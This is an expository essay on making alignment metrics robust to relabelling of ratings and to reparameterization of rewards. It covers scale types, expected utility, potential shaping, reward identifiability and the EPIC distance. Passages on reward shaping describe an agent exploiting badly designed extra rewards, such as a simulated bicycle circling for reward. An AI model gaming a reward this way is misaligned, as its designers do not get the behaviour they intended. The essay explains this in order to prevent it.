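# Making alignment metrics robust to rescaling and reparameterization of outcomes

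## What does it mean for a verdict to depend on how outcomes are numbered?

Alignment evaluation is the attempt to measure how far an AI system behaves as people want it to. Graders, who may be people or other AI models, rate a system's responses or pick the better of two. Developers train systems on numerical rewards, and researchers summarize the results as an average, a percentage or a rank. The verdict is the final conclusion, such as "model A is better than model B" or "this model passes". Some of the numbers behind a verdict are conventions. A rating form can run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, and the graders' opinions may give no reason to prefer one spacing of the labels to another. This becomes a problem when changing the convention changes the verdict, which can happen in very small examples.

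Suppose a grader rates each response from two models, A and B, to three prompts on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Someone then relabels the five ratings as 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10. The grader's opinions stay the same, and a better response still gets a higher number.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, labels 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
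| B, labels 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| A, new labels | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B, new labels | 1 | 9 | 10 | 6.67 | 9 |

B has the higher mean on the old form, but A has the higher mean on the new one. On the old form, B scores 2 points below A on the first prompt and a total of 3 points above A on the other two. On the new form, B's lead on those two prompts is still 3, but its deficit on the first is 7. B has the higher median on both forms and beats A on two of the three prompts each time. These results stay the same because the median and the count of prompts won depend only on the order of the ratings.

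The median isn't necessarily the better metric. If a rating of 1 means that a response could get somebody killed, an evaluator may well want a metric that drops sharply when one appears, and the median of three ratings stays the same however low the worst one is. But anyone who reports the mean should give the reader some reason for the spacing between ratings.

### Scale types

Whether the new labels are as good as the old ones depends on what the grader established by assigning the numbers. The usual vocabulary for this comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members remained divided over what measurement is. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind depends on which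 comparisons the measurer can make.

| Scale | What the measurer can establish | Changes of number that keep it | Statistics that become usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | counts, most common class |
| Ordinal | also which is greater | any strictly increasing function | median, percentiles |
| Interval | also which differences are equal | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | mean, standard deviation |
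| Ratio | also which ratios are equal | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | coefficient of variation |

Measurement theorists call the changes in the third column admissible transformations, meaning that they alter the numbers but preserve everything the measurement established. A strictly increasing change is a monotone transformation. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant is a positive affine transformation, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Something is invariant under a set of transformations if none of them changes it. In the example, B's median changes from 4 to 9, but the response at the median is invariant. Ordinal information gives only the order of outcomes, while cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

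Several numberings can be equally correct because numbers only have to match certain relations among the things they measure. Hand (1996) illustrates this with rigid rods in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*. Laying rods side by side shows which are longer. Any numbers that rise with length record that order, and cubing them all preserves it. Suppose we also join rods end to end and require the number for the joined rod to equal the sum of the numbers for its parts. Cubing breaks this rule, but converting inches to centimetres does not. Each further relation that the numbers have to match leaves fewer admissible transformations.

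A grader who rates single responses from 1 to 5 puts them in order, but nobody has compared the step from 1 to 2 with the step from 4 to 5. Survey researchers call a single question with ordered answers a Likert-type item. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on research into human-computer interaction, reports wide agreement that analysts should not treat such items as evenly spaced quantities, though researchers still disagree about scales that combine several related items. AI leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as if the intervals were equal, according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026).

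### Meaningful statements

Scale types lead to a test for whether a sentence is meaningful. In *Measured Inference*, the philosopher Mayo-Wilson starts with the example that Ada is "three taller" than Boris. If this is true in inches, it is false in feet, and without a unit it is nonsense. By contrast, "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" is either true in every unit or false in every unit. In general, a sentence that describes an attribute without naming a scale is meaningful if its versions on the permissible scales are all true or all false.

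For the two models, "B's responses are better on average than A's" is true with the labels 1 to 5 and false with the new ones. If the ratings are only ordinal, both labellings are permissible, so the sentence has no truth value. "B's median response is better than A's" is true on every permissible labelling. If the ratings were on an interval scale, the claim about averages would be meaningful too. Replacing every rating x by ax + b, where a > 0, turns a mean m into am + b, so the difference between two means is multiplied by a and keeps its sign. "B's responses are twice as good" would still not be meaningful on an interval scale, because adding a constant to every rating changes the ratio.

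A statement that names its scale avoids this problem. "B's mean on the 1-to-5 form is higher" is true as stated. The problem arises when a reader leaves out the form and concludes only that B's mean is higher.

Claims about improvement have the same weakness, even when the raw numbers are ordinary percentages. Mayo-Wilson retells an argument that the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made in 1978 about memory experiments. Two groups memorise letters and try to recall them at two later times. Suppose recall falls by about 25 percentage points in one group and by 8 in the other. The first group has not necessarily forgotten faster, because recall is only a sign of memory strength. If the curve linking recall to memory strength is steep in one region and flat in another, memory strength may have dropped by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second. We could conclude that the first group forgets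 faster if recall were a linear function of memory strength, but the experiment does not establish that. Anyone who compares a model's rise from 50% to 60% on a safety test with another's rise from 90% to 95% needs a similar assumption.

### Do scale types forbid anything?

Statisticians have argued for almost eighty years about whether to use means and standard deviations on ordinal scales. Stevens wrote that, strictly, they should not be used, but that the practice often leads to fruitful results and banning it would probably serve no good purpose. He asked for caution instead, because such averages are in error to the extent that the intervals on the scale are unequal. Later textbook writers turned this advice into a prohibition.

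Others rejected the whole approach. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that people who use Stevens's categories to choose a statistical method ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Hand reports that the core of the objection is that statistical procedures make assumptions about how numbers are distributed, but not about where they came from.

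Mayo-Wilson resolves this by asking what the conclusion is about. Suppose a chief executive asks 50 employees how satisfied they are, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the company's policy on sexual harassment. Men average 3.2, women 2.1, and a standard test finds the difference statistically significant. The executive can conclude, without any theory of measurement, that men and women fill in the form differently. Concluding that they differ in satisfaction, or that women are more likely to quit, requires a further assumption about how the form relates to attitudes or behaviour. Mayo-Wilson calls the first conclusion a statistical hypothesis and the others research hypotheses. This distinction seems right, and it applies directly to alignment, where "B has the higher mean on this form" is a statistical hypothesis and "B is better aligned" is a research hypothesis. Verdicts in alignment are nearly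 always research hypotheses.

An evaluator could instead define alignment as the mean score on this form. Hand calls this operational measurement, in contrast to representational measurement, in which numbers stand for relations that exist independently of the measurement. Under an operational definition, the number is unique, and relabelling the form defines a different quantity. Hand defends this approach when the resulting number predicts other things well. An average of ordinal ratings that reliably predicted harm in use would therefore be worth having, whatever its scale type. Without such evidence, the evaluator is still free to choose the labels, and that choice can greatly affect the result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that some monotone relabelling can reverse virtually any finding from scales of this kind, though not every such relabelling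 is plausible and some patterns of ratings rule out a reversal.

### Where AI metrics fall

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts some common AI measurements into the four types. A model's architecture is nominal. Its leaderboard rank is ordinal, because ranks show which model did better but not by how much. Training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio measurements because they have a true zero. Perrier's interval example is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers.

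Perrier also proposes that anyone who publishes a measurement declare four things: the objects and the relations among them, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the group of transformations that leave the measured information unchanged. The last is the set of admissible transformations, and hardly any alignment metric is published with it. The proposal is an outline, and Perrier acknowledges its gaps. Deciding which scale type suits which attribute remains a major problem, and when one model does better than another on some tasks and worse on others, there may be no single ordering to represent with numbers.

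A number's scale type depends on what the number is used to measure. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, averaged 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. As a share of problems solved, this figure has a true zero, so doubling it means solving twice as many problems, but equal differences in it have not been shown to reflect equal differences in mathematical ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and objects that such a score depends on the benchmark as much as on the system and gives little idea of which problems the model will solve. The paper instead proposes 18 scales for what a task demands, with written criteria for each level.

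Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tie those levels to the share p of the world's population that would get an item right. The item's level is −log p, to some base B. With base 10, an item that one person in ten can solve has level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve has level 2. They treat the levels as a ratio scale, which is partly justified, because changing the base multiplies every level by the same constant and so keeps the harder item at twice the level of the easier one. But the logarithm is only one possible choice of scale. The plain rarity 1/p puts items in the same order and gives the harder item ten times the value of the easier one. "Twice the level" therefore describes rarity among people on a logarithmic scale, and a separate argument is needed to show that it means twice the ability.

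Safety metrics include judgments of how bad an outcome is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed rating schemes for hidden value judgments, including by examining whether the severity scales in safety benchmarks support an ordinal or a cardinal reading. A severity scale on which a 4 counts as much as two 2s contains such a judgment, even if no one intended it.

### From order to gaps: utility

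Economists faced the same problem with preferences. Utility is a number attached to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If the numbers represent only the order of preference, utility is ordinal. For an agent who prefers x to y and y to z, the utilities 3, 2, 1 then work as well as 100, 2, 1. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how economists' ordinal view of utility threatened the principle that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. That average depends on the gaps between the utilities, which are arbitrary if utility is ordinal.

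Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty contain more information than choices between sure things. John von Neumann found a simpler version of the idea and published it with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Their method uses the worst outcome w, the best outcome b, and an outcome x in between. The agent chooses between x for certain and a gamble that yields b with probability p and w otherwise, with p rising from zero until the agent is indifferent. If w has utility 0 and b has utility 1, then the utility of x is the value of p at which the agent is indifferent.

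This gives a consistent result only if the agent's preferences meet some conditions. The agent must rank all gambles without cycles. Some probability must produce the indifference just described. And mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who meets such conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

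The resulting numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation, for a reason that takes only a few lines. Suppose that two utility functions, u and v, both fit the agent's choices. The indifference at p means that

u(x) = p·u(b) + (1 − p)·u(w),

and v satisfies the same equation with the same p. Solving the first equation for p and substituting into the second gives v(x) = a·u(x) + c, where a is (v(b) − v(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)), a positive number, and c is a constant. The zero and the unit are free, and the ratios of gaps are not.

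This shows what would settle the dispute between the two rating forms. If the labels 1 to 5 are utilities, a response rated 3 is exactly halfway between the worst and the best, and the grader would swap it for a gamble between a 5 and a 1 whenever the chance of the 5 exceeded 50%. With the new labels, the same response is seven ninths of the way up, and the grader would accept the gamble only if that chance exceeded 78%. These are different preferences, and asking the grader about gambles could distinguish them. Given the answers, comparing means would be meaningful for that grader, since the mean over three prompts is the expected utility of drawing one of the three at random.

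But rating forms almost never ask about gambles. Even if they did, the answers would reflect both how good the grader finds the middling response and how much the grader dislikes risk, and the method does not separate the two.

### Rewards and pairwise scores

Two formalisms from AI represent preferences as numbers, and both use the differences between those numbers. The first is the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a starting state or a distribution over starting states. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from state s, by action a, to state s′. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, usually with the reward t steps ahead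 multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Since a policy's value is a sum of rewards, a monotone change to the rewards can change which policy is best. Without discounting, a policy that earns 2 and then 2 beats one that earns 3 and then 0, by 4 to 3. Cubing every reward reverses the ranking, because the first policy then totals 16 and the second 27.

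The other is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into scores. Developers often have no reward function to write down for a chatbot. They collect judgments about which of two responses is better and train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to agree with them. In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

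and θ_A and θ_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference enters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Evaluators fit the same formula to whole models to build leaderboards, and Katoch and colleagues add terms to it for biases of the judge.

### Three kinds of change

Relabelling the rating form renumbers the outcomes without changing the outcomes themselves. The concepts of scale type and meaningfulness deal with this kind of change. A verdict can also depend on how an evaluator counts, names or describes the outcomes, and a metric that is robust to renumbering may not be robust to changes in these.

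Recounting changes how often an outcome appears. If the test set in the example contained the first prompt three times, perhaps in slightly different words, B's ratings would be 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5, and A's would be five 3s. A would then lead on the mean (3 against 2.4), the median (3 against 1) and the count of prompts (three to two). Recounting would thus reverse the verdicts of the median and the count, which no relabelling could change. Renaming outcomes, like recounting them, leaves their content unchanged. Katoch and colleagues point to language-model judges that favour whichever response appears in a particular slot, regardless of quality, so swapping the labels "first" and "second" can change the winner.

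Redescribing outcomes means expressing the same outcomes in different features or units. Suppose an evaluator records each response's length and number of errors, and asks which of two responses is closer to a model answer of 100 words with no errors. One response has 103 words and no errors, and the other has 100 words and two errors. If the evaluator measures length in words, the distances are 3 and 2, so the response with errors is closer. Measuring length in hundreds of words changes the distances to 0.03 and 2, which makes the error-free response closer.

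## Which changes to a reward function leave its preferences unchanged?

The order of the rewards isn't enough to rank policies, since cubing every reward can change which policy is best even though it preserves their order. But many changes to the numbers leave the ranking of policies the same, so an evaluator who compares two reward functions number by number will find differences that have no effect on it. Researchers have worked out exactly which changes affect the ranking in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

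A trajectory is one run through the environment, its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the dynamics are the environment's next-state probabilities.

### Scaling and potential shaping

The simplest change that preserves preferences is to multiply every reward by the same positive constant c, so that R₂ = c·R₁. With c = 10, policies worth 3 and 2 become worth 30 and 20, and their order stays the same. A training algorithm may still behave differently when rewards are larger.

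Potential shaping is less obvious. Developers often add extra rewards to guide a system towards a goal that would otherwise take it a long time to find, but this can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle on a row of four places leading to a goal. Each step between places has a reward of −1, the step into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the developer adds 3 to the reward for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point.

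Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this risk. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then add to each step the discounted potential of the state it reaches, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the four places have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gains an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Going back and forth gives a total reward of -2, as it did before the developer added anything.

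The general proof is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel and the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the trajectory goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. A policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount and preserves the ranking of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this argument works for any dynamics.

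Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, provided that trajectories never end. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere, shaping adds −9 + 10 = 1 to the reward at each step, which raises every policy's value by 10. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that looping gives no advantage because the discounted total of the shaping rewards is the same for every policy. The example contradicts the common explanation that shaping is safe because a loop earns no shaping reward, since every step of every loop here earns 1.

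Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is preferred if the task can end. Suppose one policy finishes in a single step with a reward of 5, and another continues forever and earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step until the task ends gives the first policy a return of 6 and the second a return of 10. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) exclude such cases in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by requiring the potential of an end state to be 0.

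Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates in full. If an added reward does not have the potential form, then for some dynamics and some original rewards, every policy that is optimal with the addition is suboptimal without it. A developer who knows nothing about the environment therefore cannot safely add a reward of any other form.

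### Moving reward between possible next states

Knowing the dynamics allows one more change. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on where a step leads, and when that is uncertain, only the expected reward affects a policy's value. Skalse and colleagues define S′-redistribution as any change that keeps this expectation for every state and action:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)], where S′ is the random next state.

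Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and gives a reward of 4 for reaching x and 0 for reaching y. The expected reward is 2, and it stays the same if the two rewards become 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. The reward for an impossible transition can change freely because it has zero weight in the expectation. If rewards depend only on the state and action, they can't be redistributed this way because they are the same for every next state.

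### Ranking every policy or finding the best one

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers, one for each transition. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these numbers, where each transition's weight is how often the policy makes it, with later occurrences discounted. Shaping and redistribution move the rewards only in directions that change every policy's sum equally. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), removing those directions leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions,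 where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Here that is 30, so the other 370 dimensions have no effect on the ranking of policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore removes them before measuring the distance between reward functions.

Far more changes are possible if only the optimal policy has to stay the same. Consider a system that can answer a question correctly, admit that it doesn't know, or make something up, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Changing these to 3, 1 and 2 leaves the correct answer as the best choice, as does changing them to 3, −1000 and 2.9. When there are many steps, the condition is that some function Ψ, which gives the new optimal value of each state, satisfies

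E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under R₁. Anyone can choose Ψ freely and then make each of the other actions as bad as they like. Skalse and Abate prove that, except when there is one state with two actions, some reward functions share all their optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

This difference matters because trained systems are rarely optimal. A system that often can't find the correct answer has to either admit ignorance or bluff, and the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 2 rank those two options in opposite orders. An evaluator comparing two imperfect models therefore needs the ranking, which can differ between two reward functions even when they have the same best policy.

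### Why order is not enough under uncertainty

When outcomes are uncertain, a monotone transformation can change the best choice even in a one-step decision. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 4 and an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble is better, with an expected reward of 4.5. Taking square roots turns the rewards 9, 4 and 0 into 3, 2 and 0, which preserves their order. But the gamble's expected reward is now 1.5, so the sure reward of 2 is better.

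If the agent could pick one of the three outcomes directly, taking the square root would not change its choice, because the outcome with reward 9 would still have the highest reward, 3. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, as they do for expected utility. So a reward function that ranks outcomes in the same order as the true one can still lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

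### What each kind of data determines

When developers learn a reward function from data, many reward functions can fit even unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues treat each data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If the data are demonstrations, for example, f(R) is the behaviour of an agent whose reward function is R. They put two reward functions in the same group whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), and call the set of groups the invariance partition of f. Unlimited data can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is. In the language of measurement theory, the changes that keep a reward function within its group are the admissible transformations of a reward learned from that source.

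A use of the reward function is also a function of it. If the goal is to find the optimal policies, g(R) is the set of policies that are optimal under R. The data are sufficient for this use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

so that any remaining uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to the result. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and call f no more ambiguous than g. The same relation compares two data sources. When neither is at least as informative as the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone.

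The table gives their main results for unlimited data. The last column also relies on Skalse and Abate's theorem about rankings and applies only to the environment that produced the data.

| Data | Changes of reward that the data cannot detect | Enough to rank all policies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent that uses every optimal action | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | no, except in special cases |
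| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational agent | potential shaping, S′-redistribution | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | rewards for impossible transitions | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | positive scaling and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments also any monotone transformation that keeps zero at zero | not always |
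| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | positive scaling; potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions | yes |

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes an action with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β is a positive constant. It therefore makes small mistakes more often than large ones, and how often it takes each action shows how much worse one action is than another. An optimal agent makes no mistakes, so its behaviour doesn't show this.

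The result for lotteries applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to whole trajectories, with each trajectory's return as its utility. Choices between lotteries determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation, which corresponds to scaling the rewards and shaping them with a potential that is the same at every starting state. If the potential differed between two starting states, shaping would shift the returns from those states by different amounts, and comparing lotteries over trajectories from both states would reveal the difference.

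All these results depend on the data coming from the assumed process. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when the analyst assumes a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational but it isn't. The learned reward is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only if the demonstrator differs from the model in nothing but its value of β. It is guaranteed to give the correct optimal policies under the much weaker condition that the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and the most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones.

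### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

A grader who makes mistakes provides more information than one who doesn't. Take the outcomes worth 9, 4 and 0 again. A perfect grader always prefers 9 to 4 and 4 to 0, and would give the same answers if the rewards were 3, 2 and 0, so we can't tell from these answers, however many we collect, whether the gamble is better than the sure thing.

Now suppose that the grader follows the Bradley-Terry model, with returns as the scores. Skalse and colleagues call this Boltzmann noise and include a constant β, so that the probability of preferring a trajectory with return G₂ to one with return G₁ is σ(β(G₂ − G₁)). The two sets of rewards then lead to different frequencies. With β = 1:

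| Rewards | Prefers the best to the middle | Prefers the middle to the worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 4, 0 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| 3, 2, 0 | 73.1% | 88.1% |

The frequencies in the noisy data show how large the gaps between returns are, whereas noiseless data show only which return is larger. The scale of the gaps can be determined only if β is known, because doubling β and halving every return would produce the same frequencies.

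This argument depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise. If a grader picks the wrong outcome 10% of the time, however large the gap, the choices reveal only the order of the outcomes. A more troubling grader follows the logistic curve but responds to the difference between the square roots of the returns. With true returns of 9, 4 and 0, this grader would produce the second row of the table. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann noise would infer rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and wrongly recommend the sure thing. Collecting more comparisons of these outcomes would not expose the error, because the analyst's model would fit all three pairs perfectly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that many other kinds of noise do not reveal cardinal information as Boltzmann noise does.

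They also assume unlimited data. Distinguishing 99.3% from 98.2% means telling apart rates of about 7 and 18 mistakes per thousand judgments, and a typical pair of responses gets far fewer than a thousand.

Noiseless comparisons can sometimes reveal gaps too, if the grader compares sequences. With γ = 0.9, earning 4 twice and then nothing is worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, which is less than earning 9 once. After taking square roots, the same sequences are worth 3.8 and 3, so a single comparison rules out one of the two reward functions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) includes a theorem that if γ is at least 0.5, two reward functions that order all conceivable trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a positive affine transformation. But most conceivable trajectories are impossible in any particular environment.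 If the environment branches like a tree and every run ends at a leaf, as in the choice between the sure 4 and the gamble, the returns of the possible trajectories need not be related in this way.

### A new environment

Two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may rank policies differently in another, because S′-redistribution depends on the dynamics. For example, an action might lead to x or y with equal chance during training, with a reward of r for x and −r for y. The expected reward is zero whatever r is, so demonstrations from this environment contain no information about r. If x has a 60% chance after deployment, the expected reward becomes 0.2r, which is 10 if r is 50 and −10 if r is −50.

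Skalse and colleagues prove that, for the states and actions whose dynamics differ between the two environments, an S′-redistribution of the true reward can produce any expected rewards in the new environment while remaining equivalent to the true reward in the old one. If the dynamics change in enough places, the learned reward is almost unconstrained in the environment where the system will use it.

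Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and the other directions work the same way. We can add two reward functions to their example. The first gives 1 for any step to the right, and the second gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both reverse the signs for steps to the left. On the slippery grid, both give an expected reward of 1 for trying to go right. Without the slipping, the first rewards the agent for going right and the second rewards it for going left.

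The theorem holds however small the change in dynamics is, but a smaller change requires more extreme rewards. If the chance of x rises only to 51%, the expected reward is 0.02r, so r has to be 500 to produce an expected reward of 10. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected reward in this example stays within 0.02 of zero. The theorem assumes no such limit, and it relies on rewards that can depend on the next state.

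Demonstrations cannot distinguish between reward functions that give each step the same expected reward, because the demonstrator's behaviour depends only on expected rewards. A grader who compares trajectories sees whether a step led to x or to y, so comparisons with Boltzmann noise can determine r. They do not determine the reward for transitions that were impossible in training but become possible after deployment.

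Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem with potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate state. Giving that state a potential of 100, with γ = 0.9, adds 90 to the reward for entering it and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. The return through the intermediate state changes by 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the same rewards are discounted with γ = 0.8, the return changes by 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, which may be enough to make the detour the better route. Raising the potential increases this difference without limit.

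Data from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. Let r_x and r_y be the unknown rewards for reaching x and y. Data from the training environment can determine at most their average, 0.5r_x + 0.5r_y. Data from an environment where x has a 60% chance and y has a 40% chance can determine 0.6r_x + 0.4r_y, and the two equations together determine both rewards.

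## How can two reward functions be compared without scale getting in the way?

Researchers commonly check how close a learned reward function is to the true one indirectly, by training a policy on the learned reward and measuring how well it does under the true reward, which is usually known in a benchmark. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and explains that it can mislead. If training fails, a good reward looks bad. The method also misses errors about situations that the policy never reaches. For example, a learned reward that gets the best option right but swaps the second and third passes the test as long as the best option is available.

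Comparing the reward functions directly avoids these problems, but the comparison has to ignore differences that don't affect preferences.

### Why subtraction fails

The L2 distance between two reward functions depends on their scale, so it can be large when they express the same preferences and small when they express opposite ones. It is calculated by squaring the difference in reward at every transition, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In a one-step decision with three possible outcomes, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 100, 200) express the same preferences, even over gambles, but the L2 distance between them is 221. The rewards (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0, −0.01, −0.02) express opposite preferences, but the distance between them is only 0.045. Skalse and colleagues point out that both errors can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying a reward function by a big enough constant moves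 it as far from the original as we like, and shrinking it brings it as close as we like to its own negative.

Correlation solves this problem. The Pearson correlation ρ between two lists of numbers is 1 if one list is a positive affine transformation of the other, and −1 if it is a negative one. Gleave and colleagues turn it into a distance between 0 and 1:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

| Compared with (0, 1, 2) | Correlation | Pearson distance |
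| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 10, 20) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 10) | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (2, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

The rewards (0, 1, 10) and (0, 1, 2) rank the outcomes in the same order, but the distance between them is 0.21 because the relative sizes of the gaps differ. An agent with rewards (0, 1, 2) prefers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes to the middle one if the chance of the best is above 50%, while an agent with rewards (0, 1, 10) needs only a chance above 10%.

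The Pearson distance also has a geometric meaning. If we subtract the mean from each list and treat the results as arrows, the distance is the sine of half the angle between them. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant changes the length of its arrow but not its direction, so it doesn't affect the distance. For (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10), the angle is about 25 degrees.

These figures count each outcome equally. If we left out the best outcome, the remaining rewards would be (0, 1) under both reward functions, and the distance would fall from 0.21 to 0. The coverage distribution specifies which situations to include and how much weight each gets. Using correlation removes the arbitrary scale of the rewards but makes the result depend on the coverage distribution.

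### Removing potential shaping

Correlation does not remove potential shaping, which adds different amounts to different transitions. Gleave and colleagues therefore canonicalise each reward function before correlating them, which means replacing it with a standard representative that is the same for all its shaped versions. They call the full procedure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The canonical reward is

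C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states drawn independently from some fixed distribution and A is a randomly drawn action. The idea is that the average reward for leaving a state reveals that state's potential, so adding and subtracting such averages can cancel it.

To see this, let m be the average potential, and shape R with a potential Φ. The four terms change as follows:

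- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- γR(s′, A, S′) changes on average by γ²m − γΦ(s′).
- −R(s, A, S′) changes on average by −γm + Φ(s).
- −γR(S, A, S′) changes on average by −γ²m + γm.

These changes add up to zero.

In an example with two states, x and y, one action and γ = 0.9, the true reward is zero everywhere, and a developer has shaped it with a potential of 0 at x and 10 at y. The shaped reward is 9 for going from x to y, −10 for going from y to x, 0 for staying at x and −1 for staying at y. To canonicalise the step from x to y, we start with 9, add 0.9 times the average reward for steps that start at y (−5.5), subtract the average reward for steps that start at x (4.5), and subtract 0.9 times the overall average (−0.5). This gives 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0, which is the true reward.

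The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution. It is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric, it can be zero for two reward functions that are not identical, and the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The last property helps when the true reward is hard to query. If a stand-in that is easier to query is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, then the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one.

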